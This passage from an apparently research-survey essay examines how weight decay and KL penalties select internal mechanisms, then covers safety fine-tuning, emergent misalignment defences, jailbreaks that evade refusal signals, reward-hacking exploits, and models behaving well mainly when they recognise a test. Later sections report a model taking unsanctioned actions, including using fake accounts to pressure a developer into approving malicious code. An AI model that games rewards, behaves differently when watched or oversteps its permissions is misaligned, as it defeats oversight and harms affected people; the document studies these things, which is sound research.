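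The experiment does not establish that such a tie exists. The runs lasted up to 50 million steps, with two seeds per setting, and a moderate penalty might only have delayed the fading until after the runs ended. Finding the critical strength would require longer runs, or runs that start from networks already using each strategy.

The researchers also applied weight decay to different parts of the network. Decay on the MLP layers alone reduced the fading of in-context learning, as did decay on the layers that process the images. Decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent it. Earlier work had found that MLP layers store much of what a model memorizes, so these results are consistent with decay there making memorization harder. Two networks with the same λ can thus end up with different strategies because the penalty covers different weights, so λ alone does not fully describe the experiment.

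Competition for space inside the network may explain why in-context learning and in-weights learning do not simply coexist. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They conclude that width slows the loss of in-context learning mainly by reducing interference between the circuits.

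### Strategies that compete and share parts

It is strange that in-context learning appears at all if another mechanism eventually replaces it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in networks with two attention layers and no MLPs (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each prompt had two labelled images and a third to classify. In the most informative test, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network relying on the prompt would give the swapped label, while one relying on memory would give the original.

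The networks relied first on the prompt and later on memory, but the later strategy was a hybrid of the two. It worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong image. Otherwise, accuracy was barely above guessing. In effect, the network remembered which of the available labels belonged to the character. Memory-test scores were low in the 2023 experiments too, so the later strategy there may also have been partly a hybrid.

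The two strategies share the second layer of their circuit. In the first strategy, attention heads in layer 1 attach information about each image to the label that follows it. Heads in layer 2 then find the label whose image matches the new one and copy it. In the hybrid, the layer 1 heads attend to the label itself instead of the preceding image, and layer 2 still finds a label and copies it. When the researchers replaced layer 2 in earlier saved copies of the network with its final version, in-context learning still rose and fell as before, except at the very start of training. A researcher who looked only for the copying heads in layer 2 would find them both before and after the switch, and could conclude that the strategy had not changed.

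The shared layer 2 also explains why in-context learning appears. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but learned quickly when given the finished layer 2 from an ordinary run. As the hybrid slowly develops, it therefore helps in-context learning form first.

That help is available only early in training. The researchers trained a network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then continued training saved copies on data that allowed both strategies. Early copies developed in-context learning temporarily, but later copies never did. The order of training conditions can therefore determine whether a mechanism ever appears.

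Singh and colleagues summarize this interaction in a small mathematical model with the loss

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

Here a, b, c and d are lists of numbers to learn, the stars mark their target values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another. In-context learning needs a, the hybrid needs d, and both need b and c. The number α sets how strongly a and d compete. The number μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run by leaving some loss even when a, b and c match their targets.

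The reason for the fading is easier to see once b and c have reached their targets. If a and d are then single numbers with targets of 1, and μ and α are both 0.1, the loss becomes

((1 − a)² + 0.1) · (1 − d)² + 0.1a²d²

In-context learning alone (a = 1, d = 0) has a loss of 0.1, while the hybrid alone (a = 0, d = 1) has a loss of zero. Starting from in-context learning alone, a small increase in d lowers the loss, so d starts to grow. The last term then pushes a down, which lets d grow further, until only the hybrid remains. If μ is zero, in-context learning alone already has zero loss and nothing makes d grow. In the full model, d has 160 entries and a has only 20, so the hybrid develops more slowly and in-context learning appears first.

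According to the model, in-context learning should persist if it is as accurate as the hybrid. Singh and colleagues tried to make it equally accurate by using a matching image in the prompt that was identical to the new image, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of fading in the larger 2023 design. This result supports their account of the competition, but it does not test how λ affects it, because they changed the data and not a weight penalty. In the earlier trade-off, μ is the difference in loss that an L2 penalty would have to outweigh.

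### When weight decay acts

Experimenters can also change when weight decay acts while keeping its total amount the same. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* did this with small transformers that could either memorize or reason. Weight decay was applied either for all 20,000 training steps or at four times the strength during a 5,000-step window. Each of eight symbols stood for a fixed reordering of 16 items, and the network had to apply the reorderings for two symbols in sequence. It trained on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of symbols, and the other 19 tested whether it had learned to combine them.

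| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.74 |
| All 20,000 | 0.91 |

The strength of constant decay also mattered. Networks did well at strengths of 0.0003 and 0.001. They failed without decay, and they also failed at 0.003 and above unless their initial weights were small. The paper describes both kinds of failure as memorization, but a network would also fail on new pairs if decay had left it too weak to fit its training data.

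The difference between early and middle windows also appeared in deeper networks and with a simpler optimizer, but the paper's explanation for it is doubtful. The explanation is that very early decay has no effect because it shrinks both circuits equally. Yet moving the start of the window from step 0 to step 400 raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.93, although the two windows share 4,600 steps. Either decay in the first 400 steps does harm, or the 400 steps added at the end are unusually important. With the stated settings, decay directly shrinks the weights by only about 0.1% in 100 steps, so such a sharp boundary is surprising and needs replication. Late decay should also do nothing under this explanation, but the late window reached 0.74. On modular arithmetic, well-chosen constant decay led to grokking five times faster than decay in a window.

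In language models, the best time for weight decay can be much earlier. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained models with 162 million to 3.4 billion weights using Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of each update roughly constant. In models of up to 1.4 billion weights, decay during the first tenth of training improved the final loss, while an equally long period starting 60% of the way through made it worse. The length of the period mattered as well. These are the results for models with 405 million weights and a decay strength of 0.3 from the start of training:

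| Share of training with decay | Change in final loss compared with no decay |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.0145 |
| 10% | −0.0249 |
| 20% | −0.0352 |
| 50% | −0.0283 |
| 75% | +0.0112 |
| 100% | +0.0880 |

The benefit can take a long time to appear. A model with 1.4 billion weights used weight decay for the first 44% of training. When the decay ended, its loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay. It caught up only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower.

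Arefin and colleagues trace much of this to step size. Early decay left the weights smaller for the rest of training, so each update changed them by a larger proportion. When they held the weight norms fixed and imposed the same proportional step sizes, they got a similar gain. The result fits the earlier finding that weight decay raises the effective learning rate, and it does not require a change in mechanism. They measured loss and weight norms but did not look for circuits, and they ran most settings with only one seed.

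*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) showed more directly how a temporary penalty can select a solution, using a simpler problem called matrix sensing, in which a model reconstructs a hidden matrix from a limited set of measurements. The hidden matrix was sparse, meaning that most of its structure was zero. Two runs used the same total weight decay: one applied 0.01 throughout, and the other applied 0.02 for 2,500 steps and then none. Only the second brought the reconstruction error below 0.01. Its training and reconstruction errors both fell once the decay stopped, probably because the decay had steered the model towards a sparse solution but had also kept it from fitting the measurements exactly. A third run, which never used decay, overfitted even though its final penalty strength was also zero, so the final strength did not determine which solution the model reached.

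## Penalties in fine-tuning and what they change inside a model

Fine-tuning a language model starts from a network that already contains many mechanisms. The usual penalty at this stage, the KL penalty, depends only on the model's outputs. A short calculation gives its effect on the behaviour of an ideal model, but how it affects the computation inside a real one is much less clear.

### Three ways to fine-tune a model

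In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. To teach a model to refuse, for example, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals. The loss is −ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives to the supplied answer y. It contains no penalty for moving away from the original model, though a developer can add one.

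Preference optimization uses two answers to each prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also compares the two answers but needs no reference model.

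In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can subtract the KL penalty, with coefficient β_KL, from the reward.

### The best solution under a KL penalty

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exponential form of the ideal solution in a few steps. Written out for a single prompt, the average reward minus the penalty is

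Σ π(y) · r(y) − β_KL · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and the sums run over all possible answers. The probabilities π(y) must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering others. At the best solution, no such exchange improves the total, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer:

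r(y) − β_KL · (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β_KL plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β_KL) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β_KL) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory before anyone applied it to language models.

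There is only one such optimum. *Advantage Matching* (2026) explains that the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities whenever β_KL is positive, so it has a single peak. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same with an identity that also covers every other solution:

objective at π = β_KL · (ln Z − KL(π ‖ π\*))

The KL term is zero only when π equals π\*. For any other model, the objective is below its maximum by β_KL times the model's KL divergence from π\*.

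The formula also explains DPO. Writing it for two answers, taking logarithms and subtracting gives

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β_KL · [ln(π\*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π\*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]

Z cancels, so the right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO fits this expression directly to people's preferences, so it needs no separate reward model. Its own coefficient plays the same role as β_KL.

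### An exploit that a weaker penalty favours

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with either of two strategies. The reference model uses the wanted strategy with probability 0.99, and it earns a reward of 0.5. The other strategy is an exploit that takes advantage of an error in the reward function. The reference model uses it with probability 0.01, and it earns 1.0. Under the formula, the odds of the exploit against the wanted strategy are

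(0.01/0.99) · exp(0.5/β_KL)

At β_KL = 0.2, the exponential is about 12.2, so the odds are 0.123 and the exploit's share is 11%.

| β_KL | Share of the exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 1.00 |

The exploit's share rises steeply but smoothly, from 10% to 90% as β_KL falls from about 0.21 to 0.074. The two strategies are equally common at β_KL = 0.5/ln 99, or about 0.109. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce, so neither strategy disappears completely.

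If a model had to use one strategy for every answer, its best choice would jump from one strategy to the other at a single penalty strength. Always using the exploit has a KL of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61, and always using the wanted strategy has a KL of 0.01. The jump would occur at the difference in reward divided by the difference in KL, which is again 0.109. A model that can mix strategies has no such jump, because a mixture has a lower KL than the average of the two extremes.

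The critical value depends on details that a developer may not know. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β_KL, so the same coefficient can have different effects under different reward functions. A rarer exploit needs a weaker penalty to become as common as the other strategy, and if the reference model used it once in a million answers, this would happen at a β_KL of about 0.036. If both strategies earned the same reward, an exploit that started at 1% would stay there for every positive β_KL, just as equal errors made the size of λ irrelevant in the menu of mechanisms.

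### Further causes of a jump

A true jump in the best solution needs a cause outside the formula, and one candidate is the network itself. The formula treats the probability of each answer as freely adjustable, but a real network produces all its probabilities from one set of weights and may be unable to match the ideal, π\*. Its best solution is then the achievable one with the smallest KL distance from π\*, and that solution can change abruptly.

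Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reference model gives the correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. As the KL penalty weight β_KL approaches zero, the ideal model stops giving wrong answers but keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, at 20%, 44% and 36%. Dymetman then compares fixed alternatives, including one that keeps nearly those proportions and is correct 93% of the time, and another that gives 88% of its probability to a single answer and is correct 98% of the time.

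The second alternative earns 0.05 more reward, but its KL from the reference model is about 0.78 higher, so it is better only when β_KL is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. A network that could represent only these two alternatives would jump from varied answers to nearly identical ones as β_KL fell below that value. Dymetman argues that lowering β_KL likewise pushes real networks that cannot represent the ideal towards a smaller and smaller set of correct answers. The five-answer example proves that this can happen, but it does not establish how closely a large language model can approach the ideal.

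Even a model that fully optimizes the penalized objective can concentrate on a few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution, and that weak penalties tend to make it narrow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a few answers to maximizing average reward. In that account, the KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers must tune the penalty carefully.

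Limited exploration can also produce an apparent jump. In reinforcement learning, an answer's reward affects training only if the model writes that answer. If the model uses an exploit with probability 0.01 in each answer and writes 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that the exploit never appears. Once it appears, training makes it more probable, so it appears more often and is reinforced further. Two runs at β_KL = 0.1 could therefore end with the exploit near 0% in one and near 60% in the other, although the best solution is the same for both.

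### Defences against broad misalignment

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One model suggested self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question.

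In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of preventing emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on insecure code or on subtly harmful advice about law, medicine or security, using 5,400 examples each time. A separate language model scored the answers. Broad misalignment is the share of bad answers to eight general questions, each asked in three formats. Narrow misalignment is the share of bad answers in the field of the training data. A good defence lowers broad misalignment without lowering narrow misalignment, because a customer's model should still learn from its training data.

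Two of the defences penalize distance from the original model. The KL penalty compares output probabilities on the training data, and the other compares activations at every fifth layer. A third defence adds a "persona vector", a pattern of activations associated with evil answers, while the model trains. The added pattern already supplies the trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Inoculation prompting does something similar with words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The last defence mixes harmless examples into the training data. In its best version, the researchers chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and removed any refusals.

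These are the averages over the four datasets for the smaller model:

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, β_KL = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on activations | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

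Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty a hundredfold. Their results for medical advice and code were:

| β_KL | Broad, medical | Narrow, medical | Broad, code | Narrow, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
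| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

Between 0 and 0.03, a stronger penalty reduced the broad misbehaviour while the model still learned the bad advice or insecure code almost fully. Above 0.03, the model also learned the advice or code less well. The results for law and security followed a similar pattern. These results are consistent with a gradual change, but with a single run at each strength and no runs between 0.03 and 0.1, the experiment could not rule out a jump. The exponential formula does not predict these percentages, because it describes models trained to maximize a reward, and these models were trained to imitate supplied answers.

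Researchers who trained models against an imperfect lie detector found that the strength of the KL penalty affected whether the models ended up honest.

The penalty on activations did almost nothing at any strength from 0.01 to 1.0. On medical advice, broad misalignment stayed between 20% and 22%. Perhaps a model can become misaligned with very small changes in its activations, or even the strongest setting was too weak to hold the activations in place. Measuring how far they moved at each strength would help decide between these explanations.

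### The cost to learning

A KL penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the symbols had new meanings. In one version, + meant multiplication and × meant addition, so 4 + 2 was 8. Without a penalty, the model learned to answer 30% of these problems correctly. With the penalty's strength, β_KL, set to 0.1, it scored 0%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm on ordinary algebra.

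This seems to be because correct answers under the new rules are improbable under the original model. But the same penalty did not prevent learning on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0% on these questions, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. We can't tell from a score of 0% how improbable the correct answers were, so the Faroese task may have required a smaller shift in probabilities than the algebra did.

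The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-weight model on school mathematics, with three seeds per setting. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with β_KL at 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0. The penalty's effect grew with its strength, as it had in the experiments on bad advice. With the persona vector, accuracy was 38.3% at the strength that had worked best against broad misalignment.

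### Did the penalty change the mechanism?

Kaczér and colleagues measured only behaviour, so we cannot tell from the lower rate of bad answers what happened inside the model. They describe a possible explanation from a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can become generally misaligned through a smaller change in its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one field. The general solution was also more stable. This resembles circuit efficiency in grokking, except that the relevant norm is that of the change in the weights rather than the weights themselves.

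If that explanation is right, the KL penalty favours a narrow solution that training would not otherwise produce. But Soligo and colleagues found that the misalignment spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one field. None improved general behaviour while keeping training loss equally low. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, though other models or fields might give different results.

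Emergent misalignment also may not be a single, stable mechanism. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but that differences in answer length explained most of this effect. It also found little evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially when different judges rate the same answers. The drop in bad answers at higher β_KL could therefore reflect the loss of a distinct mechanism, or many smaller changes that happen to lower the score.

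### Small additions to existing abilities

The main studies of the internals of safety-trained models did not vary penalty strength. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues instead varied the training method and the learning rate. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers while raising that of preferred ones.

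The researchers first trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with something to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. In English, for example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. During safety fine-tuning, the networks learned to reply to unsafe inputs with a special empty answer. The researchers then repeated some of the analysis on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, comparing the pretrained versions with the safety-trained chat versions.

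Safety fine-tuning separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, especially in the later layers. In the small transformers, the clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. They were also further apart when the learning rate was higher. To find the cause, the researchers subtracted the old weights of an MLP layer from the new ones. The difference, ΔW, responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its output lay mostly in directions that the original layer did not use.

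For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The original weights copy the first input to the first output and leave the second output at zero. Fine-tuning adds ΔW, which copies the second input to the second output. A safe input of (3, 0) gives (3, 0) both before and after fine-tuning, while an unsafe input of (3, 2) gives (3, 0) before and (3, 2) after. Later layers can use the second output as a signal to refuse, and the first output is still calculated as before.

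An attacker can avoid the signal by disguising an unsafe request so that its second input is close to zero. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, worked similarly, producing activations that resembled those of safe inputs and that ΔW hardly affected. In one set of small transformers trained with DPO, attacks that mixed safe and unsafe subject matter succeeded 97.2% of the time.

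Experiments that varied the amount of ΔW added to the original weights support this account. When the researchers added only part of ΔW, the two clusters were closer together, and when they added more than the full amount, the clusters moved further apart. Adding extra ΔW after supervised fine-tuning also made the small transformers more resistant to jailbreaks without harming their answers to safe inputs. A single direction of change in the weights therefore controlled much of the refusal behaviour, and the researchers could adjust its effect gradually.

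Earlier studies of fine-tuning, including one by Samyak Jain with other collaborators, had also found that it made small additions and left existing abilities intact. In these cases, fine-tuning kept the mechanism for carrying out a request and added another that controls whether the first one runs. This did not require an explicit penalty on distance from the original weights. Supervised fine-tuning starts at those weights and often makes only small updates, which may be enough to favour small additions.

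### Refusal circuits under three training methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that a model can learn to refuse in more than one way. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, starting from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

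To find the parts that controlled refusal, the researchers used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from the other and observed how the output changed. In the table, components with positive effects promote refusal and those with negative effects suppress it.

| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
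|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head stands out (−0.33) | One MLP layer dominates (+0.90) | Spread over MLP layers |
| Gemma | Spread evenly over components | A few MLP layers, with opposite effects (−0.44 and +0.25) | Spread evenly over components |
| Qwen | Late MLP layers promote refusal | One late MLP layer suppresses refusal (−0.36) | Late MLP layers promote refusal (up to +0.48) |

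The researchers also measured the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. This agreement across models is the strongest evidence that the training method affected the mechanism.

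The differences also affected how well steering worked. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma's activations at the layers where it was most pronounced. At the same strength, this reduced the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points in the model trained with reasoning, but by only 8 points in the model trained without it.

The models differed in behaviour as well as in their circuits. On one collection of attacks, Llama gave harmful answers to 34.3% of prompts after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. The closest match in behaviour was in Qwen, where attacks from another set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded 35.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.6% after training with reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. However, the Qwen model with ordinary fine-tuning refused 62.4% of harmless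 requests that looked dangerous, compared with 24.0% for the one trained with reasoning, so a developer who ran only the jailbreak test might have wrongly thought the two models equivalent.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion about training method than the researchers draw. They wanted to hold the data fixed, but ORPO requires pairs of answers, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. The training text with reasoning also contained explanations that the ordinary text lacked. Either difference could have influenced the circuits. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so their results do not show how much the circuits would vary between seeds with the same method.

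Measurement noise is also a problem, particularly for Gemma. When the researchers ran the same ORPO model twice, it refused 18 of the 256 harmless prompts in one run and answered them in the other. The ranking of Gemma's most important components was also unstable after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, which would be expected if many components contribute about equally. It was much more stable after training with reasoning.

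Nguyen and colleagues varied the method but did not vary the strength of any penalty, so their comparison does not show whether changing β_KL would move a model from one of these circuits to another.

### Changes in features during supervised fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) varied only the task, training separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and software tool use. To describe the changes, Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features, such as those for legal disclaimers or computer code.

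The raw activations barely changed direction. Their cosine similarity to the original activations, which is 1 for identical directions, never fell below 0.96. The features changed much more. At layer 22 of 26, their similarity fell gradually during safety training, from 0.762 after 400 examples to 0.707 after 2,000. After 2,000 examples of training on logical inference, it was 0.557.

A penalty on raw activations could therefore miss changes that matter, which may be one reason it failed in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. But the two similarities are hard to compare because each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small change in an activation can switch it on or off. Raw activations may also share a large common component that keeps their similarity high whatever else changes. A feature switching off does not prove that the model now uses a different mechanism, and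 Chopra did not test whether the changed features caused the new behaviour.

Chopra also reports that safety training affected early layers more than other training did. It switched 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task switched more features at the early layer than at the late one. These counts make the result look more precise than it is, because Chopra first found unusual directions of change and then took the ten most affected features for each. The comparison is therefore between three directions and one. Only about 7% of the features switched at layer 7 concerned safety, and none of those at layer 22 did. Many of the others related to reasoning, formatting or code.

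## The argument that safety fine-tuning could silently swap mechanisms

Studies of fine-tuning have found different refusal circuits after different training methods, and less broad misbehaviour under stronger KL penalties. They do not show whether a change in a penalty could replace the mechanism behind good behaviour while the behaviour stays the same. The argument that it could has four premises:

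1. Several mechanisms can produce the same good behaviour on all the inputs that developers use for training and testing.
2. The pressures of training, such as penalties and data, favour some of these mechanisms over others.
3. A change in those pressures can therefore change which mechanism mainly produces the behaviour, perhaps abruptly.
4. Tests on inputs like the training inputs cannot reveal the change.

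If all four hold, a silent swap during safety fine-tuning is possible, but not necessarily likely in a particular training run or common across many. A single example would be enough to show that a swap is possible, and Singh and colleagues came close to providing one in transformers whose training accuracy stayed at 100% while one strategy replaced another. To estimate how common swaps are, researchers could train many models at different penalty strengths, keep those with matching test results, and count how many rely on a different mechanism.

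### Three reasons to refuse

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb. It may have detected that the answer would help someone do harm, reacted to the word "bomb", or detected that the request belongs to a safety test. The table shows how three imaginary models would respond if each relied on only one of these mechanisms.

| Input | Detects harm | Detects alarming words | Detects tests |
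|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request for bomb instructions, in a safety test | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same request from a real user | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Disguised request from a real user | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Question about the history of bombs from a real user | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

A test made up of blunt requests would give all three models a perfect score.

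Real models that differ only in their random seeds can also pass the same test but behave differently elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. On its own, this training led models to give their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. To prevent this, the researchers used inoculation prompting, which meant adding to every training example an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With that instruction removed, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers told the models to be funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers.

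It is reasonable to count these models' mechanisms as different, because the models meet the standard of giving different results for some input. One could object that they all normally identify themselves by the same mechanism and differ only in an exception attached to it, but for safety the exception matters as much as the normal behavior. However, the experiment concerned a planted persona, and Dubiński and colleagues did not trace the circuits behind it.

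### Good behaviour that depends on recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Whenever test results improve after safety training, the model may have become better behaved, or it may only have become better at recognizing tests.

In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues encountered this problem with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Their rules forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but references to being evaluated also became more common in its reasoning. The researchers found in tests that awareness of being evaluated reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They concluded that this awareness could explain part of the improvement.

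The causal tests show that awareness of being tested matters, but they do not fully separate the two explanations, which could both be true of the same model. A cleaner test would remove this awareness from both the version before training and the version after it, then compare how they behave. If the trained version still behaved better, training must have changed something besides the model's recognition of tests.

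Removing evaluation awareness is difficult because models rarely mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in the activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They averaged the difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. More test-like prompts should score lower along the resulting direction. At each model's best layer, a real conversation scored higher than a question from an honesty benchmark in more than 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

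By contrast, only 0.2% to 6.1% of the models' answers contained even a weak sign of awareness, and the prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely than others to produce one. A developer who searched only for remarks about tests could therefore miss most of the awareness. But benchmark questions also differ from conversations in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect exam-like wording.

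Heidari and colleagues also compared successive versions of two Olmo models. The signal was present after pretraining and became stronger with supervised fine-tuning. Later training hardly changed its direction. Before safety training begins, then, a model may already have what it needs to behave well only in tests.

The cause of evaluation awareness can be unclear even when an intervention changes it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding features related to scheming to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, increased evaluation awareness about as much as adding features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model that behaves well when it recognizes a test could therefore be hiding bad intentions or trying to please the researchers.

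Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing in recent Anthropic models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. The card reports on audits in which an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures do not measure whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and cheema criticizes the card for offering little or no estimate of this.

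A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 did measure such an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a set of similar traps, but it still cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is direct evidence that, on one task, much of a model's good behaviour depended on being told that the task was a test.

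Believing that a situation is a test can also make behaviour worse. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

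Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

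### What training pressures favour

The KL penalty depends only on outputs, so it is the same whether the model detects harm, alarming words or tests, as long as all three mechanisms produce the same probabilities on the training prompts. A penalty on the weights could differ between them, since a detector for a few words might need smaller weights than a detector for harm. But which mechanism has the smaller penalty depends on what the network can already do.

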